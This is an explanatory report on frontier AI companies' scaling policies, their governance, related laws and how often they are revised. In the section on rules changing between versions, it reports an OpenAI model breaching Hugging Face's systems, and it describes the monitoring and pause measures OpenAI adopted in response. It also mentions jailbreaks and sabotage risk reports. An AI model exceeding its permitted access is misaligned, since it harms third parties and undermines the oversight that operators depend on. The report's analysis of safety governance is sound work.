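# Frontier AI Scaling Policies: How Often Companies Revise Them and Whether They Are Seen to Work

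## What a scaling policy promises, and what it would mean for one to work

A scaling policy is a set of rules in which an AI company links the safeguards its models must have to the dangerous things they can do. These policies apply to "frontier" developers, which build the most capable general-purpose models. They address severe dangers, such as a model that helps a terrorist make a pathogen or one that speeds up AI research beyond what people can supervise. The best-known are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

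Companies wrote the first of these policies voluntarily, and they can rewrite them. Anthropic alone has published nine versions since 2023. Any assessment of whether the policies work therefore has to consider how the revisions changed them.

### The if-then form

Most scaling policies share a structure that Anthropic (2026), in its announcement of version 3.0, describes as "if-then commitments". It has four parts. A capability threshold is a level of ability that would be dangerous without further protection. An evaluation tests whether a model has reached that level. If it has, the model needs certain safeguards, such as filters against misuse or security strong enough to stop thieves from copying its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, a gate prevents training, internal use or release from going on until the safeguards are in place.

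METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) argues that a rule that halts development only when tests find a dangerous ability should appeal both to people who think AI could be extremely dangerous and want a moratorium, and to people who think it is too early to worry and want to keep building. METR acknowledged that this argument depends on the tests being accurate enough. If a test misses a dangerous ability, development continues, and METR also worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms.

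### Where the idea came from

METR, then called ARC Evals, developed the idea of a scaling policy in consultation with several companies. Anthropic published the first policy on September 19, 2023, a week before METR's own essay. In its launch post, Anthropic credited METR with originating the framework. METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, the response if protections fall behind (including readiness to pause), and accountability. On accountability, it asked that changes to a policy not be made "in a rushed or opaque way". It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

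Governments took up the idea in May 2024, when Britain and South Korea announced at a summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had agreed to a common set of promises. The signatories undertake to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, according to AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They also promise to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. A company's approach "may evolve", but the company must publicly give its reasons for any change.

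METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a policy by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR found that nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release and eight include conditions for halting development. In late 2025, METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, still listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments with no published policy, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

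The three main companies use different terms for similar parts of their policies. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Part | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Capability Threshold | High and Critical, in three Tracked Categories (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement) | Critical Capability Level; for some risks also a lower Tracked Capability Level |
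| Evaluation | Preliminary and comprehensive assessments, leading to a Capability Report | Automated "scalable evaluations" and, where needed, "deep dives", leading to a Capabilities Report | Early warning evaluations, with alert thresholds set to go off before the critical level |
| Safeguards | AI Safety Level (ASL) Standards for deployment and for security | Safeguards against malicious users and against a misaligned model, plus security controls | Deployment and security mitigations; a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) at the critical level |
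| Gate | No deployment or further scaling without the required standard or equivalent interim measures | High: no release without sufficient safeguards. Critical: safeguards during development too | Further development or release only if the remaining risk is acceptable |

The gates differ in how much they depend on other companies. OpenAI may lower its requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must say so publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. Google considers the abilities and protections of other public models, among other factors. METR anticipated such exceptions in 2023, but on stricter terms. It wanted a company that kept scaling because of its rivals to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

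Anthropic has since moved further from a gate of its own. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on December 2.

### From a biological threshold to a release

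Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, is the better guide to how a full gate works, because Anthropic spelled out each step. A model reaches its CBRN-3 threshold (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons) when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.

When Anthropic has a new model, staff first ask whether it is "notably more capable" than the last model that went through full testing. The new model gets a full assessment if it shows a fourfold gain in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques have accumulated. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, can also order a full assessment. Otherwise the testing ends there.

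In the full assessment, staff identify the ways an attacker could use the model and test whether it has the skills those attacks would require. They test versions without safety training, since an attacker might steal the weights or find a jailbreak, a way of getting past the model's refusals. They also informally forecast how much better the model might perform by the next round of tests. Unless Anthropic can show that the model is far enough below the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision based on the Capability Report.

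A model that crosses the threshold needs the ASL-3 safeguards. For deployment, Anthropic must show that attackers with realistic resources are highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model, and that it can find and fix jailbreaks quickly. For security, it must protect the model's weights against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not against a state programme that targets Anthropic specifically. Anthropic expected the security standard alone to occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees.

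The same two officers then rule on a Safeguards Report. If they approve it, and a follow-up assessment shows that the model does not need the stricter ASL-4, Anthropic may release the model. If they do not approve it, Anthropic can use interim measures that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject. Failing that, it must withdraw the model or, where security is the problem, delete the weights. It must also pause training of any equally capable model until the security standard is in place.

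Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes this as a precaution, and the company kept the option of removing the protections if later tests showed that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic had started work on the safeguards before they were needed, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Because the safeguards were ready in time, the release doesn't show what Anthropic would have done if they had been late.

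The doubt about the threshold also remained. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests was not enough to show that the risk was high, and laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

### Four senses of "working"

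A policy is *followed* if the company does what the text in force requires. Reports dated before the release would be evidence of this, as would findings from an outside reviewer who can match each required step to an internal record. A missing report or a release that came before its tests would be evidence against it. Compliance is the easiest of the four senses to check. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must have a third party review about once a year whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the review does not cover outcomes.

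A policy is *binding* if it makes the company decide differently. The best evidence would be a sacrifice, such as a delayed release or a halted training run, that the company attributes to a particular clause. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that OpenAI paused some work on its coming model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, then rated the model Critical, the first to get that rating, and tied the rating to stronger safeguards. This is the right kind of evidence, although OpenAI might have slowed down for such a model without a framework. Anthropic's statement that it built better filters to comply with ASL-3 is weaker evidence because the company is describing its own motives. A long run of models that all passed their policy checks in time for the planned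 launch date would be evidence against bindingness, especially if the company had removed inconvenient clauses beforehand.

A policy is *informative* if it gives outsiders evidence they would not otherwise have. Publishing a long report is not enough. Anthropic's rule for redactions offers a reasonable standard, under which a report is "significantly redacted" if someone who reads only the public version cannot meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. If outside experts use a report to challenge the company's reasoning, it has met this standard. A report that states conclusions without test results does not meet it.

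A policy is *protective* if it lowers the risk of serious harm. This is the hardest to establish, because catastrophes are rare and a year without one proves little. Most of the evidence has to be indirect, such as how long skilled attackers need to break the safeguards or whether monitoring catches real attempts at misuse. A theft of model weights, or serious harm from an ability that no threshold covered, would count against a policy. Protection also depends on what other developers do. Google notes that some safeguards lose much of their social value unless the whole industry adopts them, and Anthropic argues that a careful company that pauses alone could leave the world less safe. If Anthropic is right, a policy could bind the company that wrote it without lowering the risk of serious harm.

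### How a company can follow a policy that does not bind it

Suppose an invented company, Halden, publishes a rule in January that if a model can guide a novice through making a known pathogen, Halden will not release it until outside testers have attacked its filters for thirty days without getting past them. In August, Halden finds that a new model has this ability, and the testers get past its filters on the fourth day. Halden has already announced a launch for September 10. On September 1 it publishes version 1.1 of its policy, which replaces the thirty-day test with a review that the safety officer considers adequate. The officer looks at the filters and approves them, and Halden releases the model on the 10th.

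An auditor who compares the launch with the policy in force that day will find nothing wrong, because Halden tested for the ability, carried out the review and got the signature. Yet the model, the filters and the launch date are the same as they would have been without a policy. The auditor would discover this only by comparing version 1.0 with version 1.1 alongside the August test results.

A real dispute resembles the Halden case in some ways. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that Anthropic had published no such definition when it released Opus 4 under ASL-3. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic's changelog for March 2025 also records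 that the company decided not to keep a commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance, reasoning that thresholds do not come naturally in discrete groups. Unlike Halden, which dropped a test that its model had just failed, Anthropic dropped a promise to write a standard, and it announced the change and its reason before the release.

### Learning, or moving the line

Halden's managers might answer that the thirty-day test was badly designed, and they might be right. On this view, companies should be expected to revise their rules often, because the technology changes every few months. Anthropic wrote in its 2023 launch post that "rapid iteration and course correction" would almost certainly be necessary, and Google expects its framework to "evolve substantially". Some revisions do seem to reflect lessons from practice. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between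 full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter cycle had led staff to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

The opposing view is that companies loosen their commitments when they are about to have to meet them. A scaling policy has value as a promise because it commits the company before commercial pressure arrives, so a company that can rewrite the policy under that pressure has promised very little. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy is the obvious example. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In 2026, Anthropic said that the higher levels might be impossible to meet alone, and that it was restructuring the policy before it reached them. A sympathetic reader may see this as candour about a promise that could not be kept, while a critic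 can cite it as an admission that Anthropic removed the requirement to pause before it applied.

Timing helps somewhat in telling the two apart. A clause that changes while no model is near it is less suspicious than one that changes in the weeks before a launch. But companies now release models so often that almost any revision will fall close to a release, so dates alone are weak evidence. Which model the new text covers is better evidence, because a company that has found a rule to be faulty can apply the old rule to the model already in testing and the new one to its successor.

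The direction of the changes over several years matters too. Early drafts will have been too strict in some places and too lax in others, so a company correcting honest mistakes should tighten some clauses and loosen others. When it loosens one, outsiders can ask whether something else now serves the same purpose, and whether the company has published evidence for the change beyond the fact that it missed the target.

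Anthropic has adopted a rule close to this for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for its safety work. Under version 3.4, it will "strive to avoid" making those goals less ambitious simply because it could not achieve them. Anthropic decides for itself when that has happened, but it has committed to keeping past roadmaps online, where others can compare them.

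## How a policy is changed: who decides, what is published and what the law requires

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each decide when and how to change their own scaling policies, and none needs outside consent. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish important changes to their safety frameworks and give reasons for them. But OpenAI and Anthropic have written separate documents to meet that requirement, so it does not directly cover changes to their scaling policies.

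### Who approves a revision

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change. The board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. Anthropic must publish the new text on or before the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog.

The Trust cannot veto a revision. It has more power over Risk Reports, Anthropic's recurring assessments of the danger from its models. Since April 2026 it can demand an outside review of a report, and the reviewers need its approval. Any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models make the danger unavoidable also needs approval from both the board and the Trust. The trustees could therefore block a decision based on that argument, but they could not by themselves block a revision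 that removed the need for their approval.

Anthropic's published record is the fullest of the three, but it gives the least detail about the largest changes. In mid-2026 Anthropic's policy page offered redlines, which are copies with every change marked, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for the two major revisions, versions 2.0 and 3.0. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers have to compare the two texts line by line to find which promises Anthropic removed in February 2026. The changelog explains eleven changes in version 2.0, but for version 3.0 it has only two sentences and a link to a blog post.

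Anthropic also decides how to describe the size of a change. On its policy page, it described version 3.1 as two clarifications that did not significantly alter the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to the definition of the AI research threshold. In this case, readers could check the redline.

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to change the Preparedness Framework. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of senior staff, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. The leadership appoints the group's members and chair, and can reject its advice. It can also act without that advice, and OpenAI states that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision. Unlike Anthropic's board, OpenAI's does not have to approve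 a revision before it takes effect.

OpenAI has promised to review the framework at least once a year, but it has set no rule about what it must publish when the text changes. For version 2 it published a changelog with twelve entries, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) gave some of the reasons. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had noticed that the new text no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models given further training). None of the twelve entries mentions this change, which a redline would have shown. Adler accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that it had updated the framework.

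It is less clear who at OpenAI drafts the changes. OpenAI's 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for maintaining the document. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded that team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

The question matters because OpenAI is rewriting the framework. It announced the rewrite on August 18, 2026, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In Version 2, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far, but the announcement came after its finding about Astra. According to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's position is that the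 old text no longer fits the systems it is building. That may well be true, but the executives who decide what to do with Astra are also choosing the rules for models like it.

Google DeepMind has published less about its procedure for changing its policy. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework provides for a review at least once a year, and sooner if the company has reason to think the framework is inadequate. It does not name an officer or board that must approve a new version. The company announced the second and third versions in blog posts that summarised the main changes.

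### What the law requires

GovAI points out that the companies' own policies served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Under all three sets of rules, the developer still writes its own framework and must then follow it.

| | California: SB 53 | European Union: Code of Practice | New York: RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 1, 2026 | Published July 2025; the European Commission's power to fine began in August 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
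| Who must comply | Developers with revenue above $500 million a year that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations | Companies that signed the Code's safety chapter, for their most capable general-purpose models | Large developers, much as in California |
| Review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months | At least once a year |
| When the framework changes | Publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, if the change is material | Keep a changelog with reasons; send the new text to the EU's AI Office within five business days | Much as in California |
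| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the AI Act itself | $1 million, then $3 million for a repeat |

California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, affects revisions most directly. It requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". A developer that violates its framework is breaking the law, even though it chose the terms itself. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case, so the campaigners who have accused OpenAI of a breach cannot sue themselves.

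The law does little to stop a company from loosening its framework. The company needs no permission, and the Act sets no standard for a good justification. The Act also doesn't define a "material" change, so the company is the first to judge whether it must explain a change publicly. Halden, the invented company that replaced a test its model had failed, could have done so under SB 53. It would have had to publish the new rule and some reason for it within 30 days, but by then its model would have been on sale for weeks. Anthropic's policy is stricter on timing, since it requires the company to publish a new version by the day it takes effect.

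Still, a written justification is useful to outsiders. Halden would have had to explain why a safety officer's review was as good as thirty days of attacks by outside testers. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, so inventing a reason would carry some legal risk.

The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a developer to show that it meets its binding obligations under the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code, but Meta refused. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a fuller version of their framework than they publish, so European officials can see changes that the public cannot. The Code is detailed enough that METR (2025) could turn it into a sample framework with blanks for a developer to fill in.

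New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it close to California's SB 53. For a company that already complies with SB 53, the act will mainly add a second enforcer and higher fines for repeat violations, rather than new rules about revising its policy.

### The document that the law can enforce

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework* alongside its existing Preparedness Framework. The new document is OpenAI's official framework under SB 53 and its public summary for the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

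The new document has its own amendment procedure, which OpenAI's legal department oversees. The department also determines which updates the document needs. Those who can propose updates include the Safety Advisory Group, the head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel. Material updates go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for compliance in the EU. OpenAI must publish the changes and its justifications within 30 days, and it must assess the whole document at least every 12 months. If an assessment finds that OpenAI has not complied with the EU Code, the company must draw up a plan to correct this.

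California can therefore penalise OpenAI for breaking the Frontier Governance Framework, but not merely for departing from the Preparedness Framework or rewriting it without giving reasons. A false public claim to have followed the Preparedness Framework might still be illegal as a misleading statement. The two documents also refer to each other in places, which could leave room for dispute in court.

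The enforceable document is in some respects broader than the Preparedness Framework. It counts a harm as severe if a single incident contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. It also covers harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had dropped from the Preparedness Framework a year earlier. However, OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and sets no thresholds for it.

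The strictest rule, however, is in the voluntary Preparedness Framework. Both texts describe the most dangerous level of cyber ability in almost the same words. If a model reaches that level, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Frontier Governance Framework has no such requirement. It bars the release of a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but lets OpenAI approve continued development if OpenAI itself judges the risk acceptable.

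Anthropic has made a similar separation, calling its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and dealing with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that could be fined for missing an ambitious goal might stop setting such goals, and a voluntary policy can cover dangers that no legislature has defined. The drawback is that a company can most freely change its best-known promises, which are the ones people usually have in mind when they ask whether it has kept its word.

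### When a rival is less careful

A company can also weaken its safeguards without revising its policy if the policy contains a competitor clause, which makes the safeguards depend on what rivals do. OpenAI added one in April 2025, reasoning that a rival's model without safeguards raises the danger to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can help.

Suppose OpenAI requires filters that stop 99 out of 100 attempts to get help with a weapon, and a rival then releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 60. An attacker will probably go to the rival, so OpenAI could argue that lowering its own requirement to 80 would now add little to the danger. Before doing so, it must "rigorously confirm" that the rival's model and its weak safeguards are real. It must also stay within the limit on overall risk, announce the change, and share information to show that it is still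 more protective than the rival.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from lowering its safeguards to the rival's level, but allow it to go most of the way. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rest of the industry becomes less safe, because each further lapse makes less difference to the total. Even without a public announcement, the Safety Advisory Group can consider the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it decides whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient.

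Critics objected as soon as the clause appeared. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Goldman and Kahn that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, took the clause as a sign that "competitive pressure—not safety" governs the company's decisions. OpenAI had anticipated the charge and said it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid such a race. That addresses the fear that companies will undercut one another without limit, but not the complaint that the least careful company sets the baseline for everyone else.

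The competitor clauses in Appendix A of Anthropic's current policy set out when a rival's conduct obliges Anthropic to do more. The first two apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the AI research threshold.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
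- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind, it must match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it does.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

None of these clauses covers a close race between several companies in which at least one is careless. Anthropic is not far enough ahead for the first clause to apply, and the second does not apply because not every competitor is safe. Appendix A therefore does not require Anthropic to delay in the kind of race that worries the critics most. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a clause applies. Version 3.1 added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases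 too, which leaves the choice with the company.

Before 2026 Anthropic had an exception closer to OpenAI's. A footnote in version 2.2 let it lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to regulate. The rules for Risk Reports partly preserve this. If the danger from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to rivals, the report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what Anthropic has done to encourage regulation.

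Google DeepMind has no comparable list of conditions. It takes rivals' models into account, but otherwise only warns, in its 2025 text, that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. This is the loosest of the three arrangements because it doesn't specify what a rival must have done or what Google DeepMind would have to announce.

Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Whether this is right depends on how rivals and governments would respond to a pause. If they would ignore it, the company would lose influence and achieve nothing. But a public halt by a leading developer might alarm regulators or shame competitors, and a promise that the company can drop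 under competitive pressure would lose that effect. When it published version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so its decision to drop the unconditional promise was based on a forecast.

OpenAI's competitor clause has no equivalent in the Frontier Governance Framework, which is the document California can enforce. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because of a rival, it would still have to show that the remaining risk was acceptable under that framework.

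## How often each company has revised its policy

By December 5, 2026, Anthropic had revised its scaling policy eight times, Google DeepMind three times and OpenAI once. The average since each company's first version was about 2.5 revisions a year for Anthropic, 1.2 for Google DeepMind and 0.3 for OpenAI. Other ways of counting narrow these differences, and one puts Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic.

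The dates below for Anthropic and Google DeepMind come from the version lists on the companies' websites. The OpenAI dates are those on the first framework (OpenAI, 2023) and on the company's announcement of version 2. METR's separate index, *Published company policies*, lists the same nine Anthropic versions by month.

| Company | Version | Date | Days since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | – |
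| | 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | 392 |
| | 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | 167 |
| | 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | 44 |
| | 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | 286 |
| | 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | 37 |
| | 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | 27 |
| | 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | 43 |
| OpenAI | Beta | December 18, 2023 | – |
| | 2 | April 15, 2025 | 484 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 | May 17, 2024 | – |
| | 2.0 | February 4, 2025 | 263 |
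| | 3.0 | September 22, 2025 | 230 |
| | 3.1 | April 17, 2026 | 207 |
| xAI | Draft | By March 2025 | – |
| | Updated framework | By December 2025 | – |
| Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Magic, Naver, G42, Cohere | First version | By March 2025 | No update recorded by December 2025 |

The last three rows, which rely on METR's work, are less exact than the rest. METR already counted twelve companies with policies in March 2025, when xAI's was still a draft. In late 2025, METR's index gave a "last updated" date for only four of the twelve (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI). California's requirement that companies publish a framework took effect on January 1, 2026, after METR compiled that index. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI may well have published a new document since then to comply, and the table would not show it.

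Google DeepMind's list ended with version 3.1 when it was last checked in July 2026. If no newer version has come out, version 3.1 was 232 days old on December 5, longer than the interval between it and the previous version. Anthropic's version 3.4 was 150 days old.

### Counting every version, or only the large ones

Anthropic's average interval between revisions is about 128 days, but its median is only about 44, because four of the revisions came close together. Between September 2023 and February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy every 222 days on average, close to Google DeepMind's average of 233. It then published four more versions in the 134 days after version 3.0, and none in the five months after that.

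If only major revisions count, Anthropic has revised its policy twice, first after 392 days and then after another 497. Anthropic counts in much the same way, since it introduced version 3.0 as the "third version" although four versions (1.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2) came before it.

 

Counting by major version numbers also changes the order of the companies. Google DeepMind's second and third versions came 263 and 230 days after the versions before them, so it has replaced its framework faster than Anthropic has. OpenAI's single interval of 484 days is close to Anthropic's 497.

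Version numbers are only a rough guide to how important a revision is. Anthropic's version 2.2 amended a single footnote, but that footnote determined which insiders the ASL-3 security standard had to guard against. Companies also differ in how many changes they put into one revision. OpenAI's only revision came with a changelog of twelve entries, while the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists fourteen points for four revisions, versions 3.1 to 3.4. If revisions are simply counted, a company that saves up its changes will look steadier than one that publishes them as it makes them.

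More than half of those fourteen points concern Risk Reports, which Anthropic had introduced only in version 3.0. A company using a new procedure for the first time can be expected to make many small amendments, so these are weak evidence that Anthropic is moving its limits. The AI research threshold is different because Anthropic redefined it in both version 3.1 and version 3.4. Anthropic explained that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

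The date of a policy's latest version is a poor measure of the age of any one threshold, because a new version can keep old rules. Axios reported in August 2026 that most of OpenAI's framework dated back to 2023, and the biological thresholds partly support this. In the 2023 text, a model could reach the Critical level in any of three ways, and version 2 kept two of them almost word for word. Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in February 2026 but made only small changes to its description of the novice who gets help with a weapon.

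### OpenAI's missing successor to version 2

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by December 5, 2026. Version 2 was then 599 days old and had lasted 115 days longer than the Beta. An average of completed intervals omits this period, so the yearly rates above are a better basis for comparing OpenAI with the other companies.

In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but gave no date. On September 1, OpenAI still used the existing framework to rate Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, posted on November 18, describes safeguards for research, internal use and release. The post covers some of what OpenAI had planned to add to the framework, but it explains the company's practices and does not revise the framework itself.

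OpenAI may have carried out its promised yearly review even though it released no new version in April 2026, since a review can end with a decision to change nothing. Unless OpenAI announces such a review, outsiders cannot tell whether it took place.

The table leaves out OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 because the Preparedness Framework stayed in force beside it. The new framework could be counted as a revision for other purposes, which would give OpenAI a second revision 408 days after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework.

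### Rules that change between versions

Companies also change their safety rules without revising the policy, so a count of policy versions misses some substantial new requirements. OpenAI's August post describes the clearest case. After one of its models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI required stronger isolation for software that runs code written by models. It also began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning (training by reward) that involves tools, for models at or above the level of one called Sol. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covered.

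Anthropic has changed its safety commitments without revising its policy. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published the one for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 10, 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap also changes on a separate schedule. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company removed a goal on October 19, 2026, after building an automated system for finding jailbreaks ahead of its January 2027 target. This did not change the policy, which stayed at version 3.4.

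In the largest recent change, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Eadicicco (2026) reported the pause on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Two days later, Anthropic's list of policy versions still ended with version 3.4. The policy already allowed the company to pause whenever it saw fit, so no revision was needed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), described the company's recent voluntary actions as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". Until it does, Anthropic can reverse them without publishing a new version or recording the change in the policy's changelog.

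### Revisions beside model releases

How often a company revises its policy should be compared with how often it releases models. Every company also releases small and specialised models, so a fair comparison needs a rule for which releases to count. The release counts here for OpenAI and Anthropic are minimums and include only models or products that the company or METR names as having been evaluated for dangerous abilities.

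| Company and period | Releases | Revisions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 to April 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| Anthropic, September 2023 to February 2026 | at least 6 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 to April 2026 | at least 3 | 3 |

OpenAI's six releases are those it listed when it published version 2 of its policy: GPT-4o, o1, Operator, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5. Operator and deep research are agents built on OpenAI's models, and excluding them lowers the ratio from six releases per revision to four. Anthropic's six are Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Opus 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Google DeepMind's count uses a looser rule, based on new generations of Gemini (2.0, 2.5 and 3), so its ratio is hard to compare with the other two.

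Even so, Anthropic has revised its policy so much more often than OpenAI that some miscounting would not change the comparison, and the gap has grown. OpenAI has released every model since April 2025 under the same version of its policy, while Anthropic published four versions in the 134 days after February 24, 2026.

When one text covers many releases, outsiders can compare how the company applied the same rule to each model, but the rule may fall behind what the models can do. Frequent revision keeps the text current but makes such comparisons harder. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section with five headings to explain what had changed in the policy since the previous report in February. Frequent revision also makes outside analysis go out of date quickly. METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve policies used Anthropic's version 2.2, and by the following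 July Anthropic had published five newer versions.

### When a company revises nothing

All twelve policies that METR compared provide for updates, yet METR's index recorded no updates at eight of the companies. A company may have left its policy unchanged because its models are still well below the thresholds, or because it wrote the policy to satisfy the Seoul commitments and then stopped paying attention to it, and the revision dates can't distinguish between these explanations.

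A better test is whether the company still uses the policy. OpenAI's version 2 was more than 500 days old, and OpenAI had already decided it was no longer adequate, but the company still used it to rate Astra Critical. For a company such as Naver or G42, the equivalent evidence would be a recent model report that applies the policy's thresholds and gives the results.

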